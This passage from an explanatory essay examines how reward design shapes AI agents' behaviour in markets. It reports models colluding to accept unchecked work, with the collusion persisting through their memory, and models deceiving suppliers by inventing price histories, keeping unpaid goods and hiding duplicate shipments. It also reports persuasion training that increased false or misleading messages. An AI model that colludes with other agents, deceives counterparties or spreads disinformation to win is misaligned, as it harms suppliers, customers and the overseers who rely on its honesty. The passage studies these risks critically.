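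Pairs often kept accepting unchecked work after hearing that the reward had stopped, and a penalty had no significant effect. When Cahyono replaced one member without restoring the reward, the newcomer never accepted unchecked work, but the remaining member sometimes still did. With the reward in place, the new pair also began to collude, even if the newcomer was a different model.

This resembles Deutsch's "crude law", since past cooperation sustained further cooperation after the incentive had gone. The collusion persisted through the models' memory. Erasing all of that memory ended the collusion in every case, but erasing only part of it often did not. Repairing the fault that had made proper checking impossible also ended the collusion immediately. The models were not setting prices, so sellers might behave differently, but a marketplace owner who finds a cartel may have to reset the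 agents as well as change their rewards.

### Rewarding rank instead of profit

Collusion fits Deutsch's theory if the sellers' goal is profit, but whether their goals are linked positively or negatively depends on how much profit they want. Suppose each seller in the pricing game wants to make at least 30. It succeeds only when the other charges the high price. If they choose prices independently, one seller's success is unrelated to the other's. If they have learned to match prices, they succeed or fail together, so the link is positive. But if each wants at least 35, only a seller that undercuts the other can succeed, so the link is negative.

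A fair objection to Deutsch's theory is that it fits both price wars and cartels, so a designer can't use it to predict which will occur. The theory of repeated games, in which sellers need memory and patience to sustain high prices, better predicted the results of Calvano and colleagues' experiment. Deutsch's theory still helps to identify the designer's mistake, which was to assume that separate rewards make agents rivals.

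Rewarding the sellers by rank would make them rivals. If the seller with the higher profit got +1, the other got −1, and both got 0 for a tie, their rewards would be opposed, as in zero-sum self-play. Two sellers charging 1.92 would do no better than two charging 1.47, so they would gain nothing by raising prices together.

Sellers would even cut prices below the ordinary competitive level. If both charge 1.47 and one drops to 1.40, its profit falls slightly, from 22.2 to 21.7, but its rival's falls to 19.2. With this demand formula, a seller can earn more than its rival by cutting its price until both charge 1.25. At that price, each makes only 12.2, while the customers' gain rises to 92.9.

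That is good for customers as long as the sellers stay in business. But a reward for rank also makes damaging a rival as useful to a seller as serving customers better, and with three or more sellers, two could still work together against a third. Neither Calvano and colleagues nor Fish and colleagues tested such a reward. An easy way to test the prediction would be to tell Fish and colleagues' models to earn more than the rival instead of as much as possible.

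### Deceiving suppliers and audiences

Agents that don't collude may profit at someone else's expense in other ways. Andon Labs reports that all three models in the September round deceived their suppliers. Claude Opus 5.5 made up price histories and misled suppliers about the terms they had agreed, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 made it a written policy to hide duplicate shipments. Competition may not be the cause, because a model gains by cheating a supplier even without a rival.

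Sellers can also harm customers without coordinating. *Institutional AI* describes Affonso's work on online platforms and sellers that separately learned to exploit the biases of AI shopping agents. Their strategies complemented each other, so both profited from the same biases.

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, looked for a similar problem in models trained to win over an audience. They had two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1-8B, sell products, campaign for political candidates and post about news stories. A model wrote two messages about the same product, candidate or story, and 20 simulated people chose between them. The researchers then trained the model on the more popular message. In a second method, they also trained it to predict what the audience had said about both messages.

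This rewards rank, since a message succeeds only by beating another. The setup allowed no collusion between the two messages, but either could win by misleading the audience. The table gives the results for the second method. Another model, GPT-4o, judged how many messages misrepresented a product or contained disinformation.

| Task | Model | Wins against its untrained version | False or misleading before | False or misleading after |
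|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

False or misleading content increased in five of the six cases, even though the models had instructions to be truthful. One trained model claimed that a watch case was made of silicone, a material the product description did not mention. Another raised the number of deaths in a bombing from 78 to 80. Both models also used more populist language in the campaign messages and encouraged unsafe behaviour more often in the posts.

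The percentages in El and Zou's summary make the trade-off look simpler than it was. The summary pairs a 4.9% gain in votes with a 22.3% increase in disinformation, but the gain came from Llama and the increase from Qwen. Some of the large relative increases also started from very low levels. For example, Llama's 14% rise in misleading sales pitches was about three more per thousand pitches.

Deception and success didn't always increase together, either. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading but hardly more popular, while Llama's social media posts became more popular and less often false. In a test with real people, 56.2% of choices favoured the trained Llama's product descriptions over the untrained version's. This supports the finding that training made Llama more persuasive, but it doesn't show that the false claims persuaded people.

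El and Zou did not train a model on ratings of one message at a time, so their results can't separate the effect of competing from the effect of trying to please an audience. The simulated customers also saw only the sales pitches and never received the products, so sellers faced no penalty for false claims. A real customer who finds that the case isn't silicone can return it or leave a bad review, which gives the seller some reason to keep customers satisfied.
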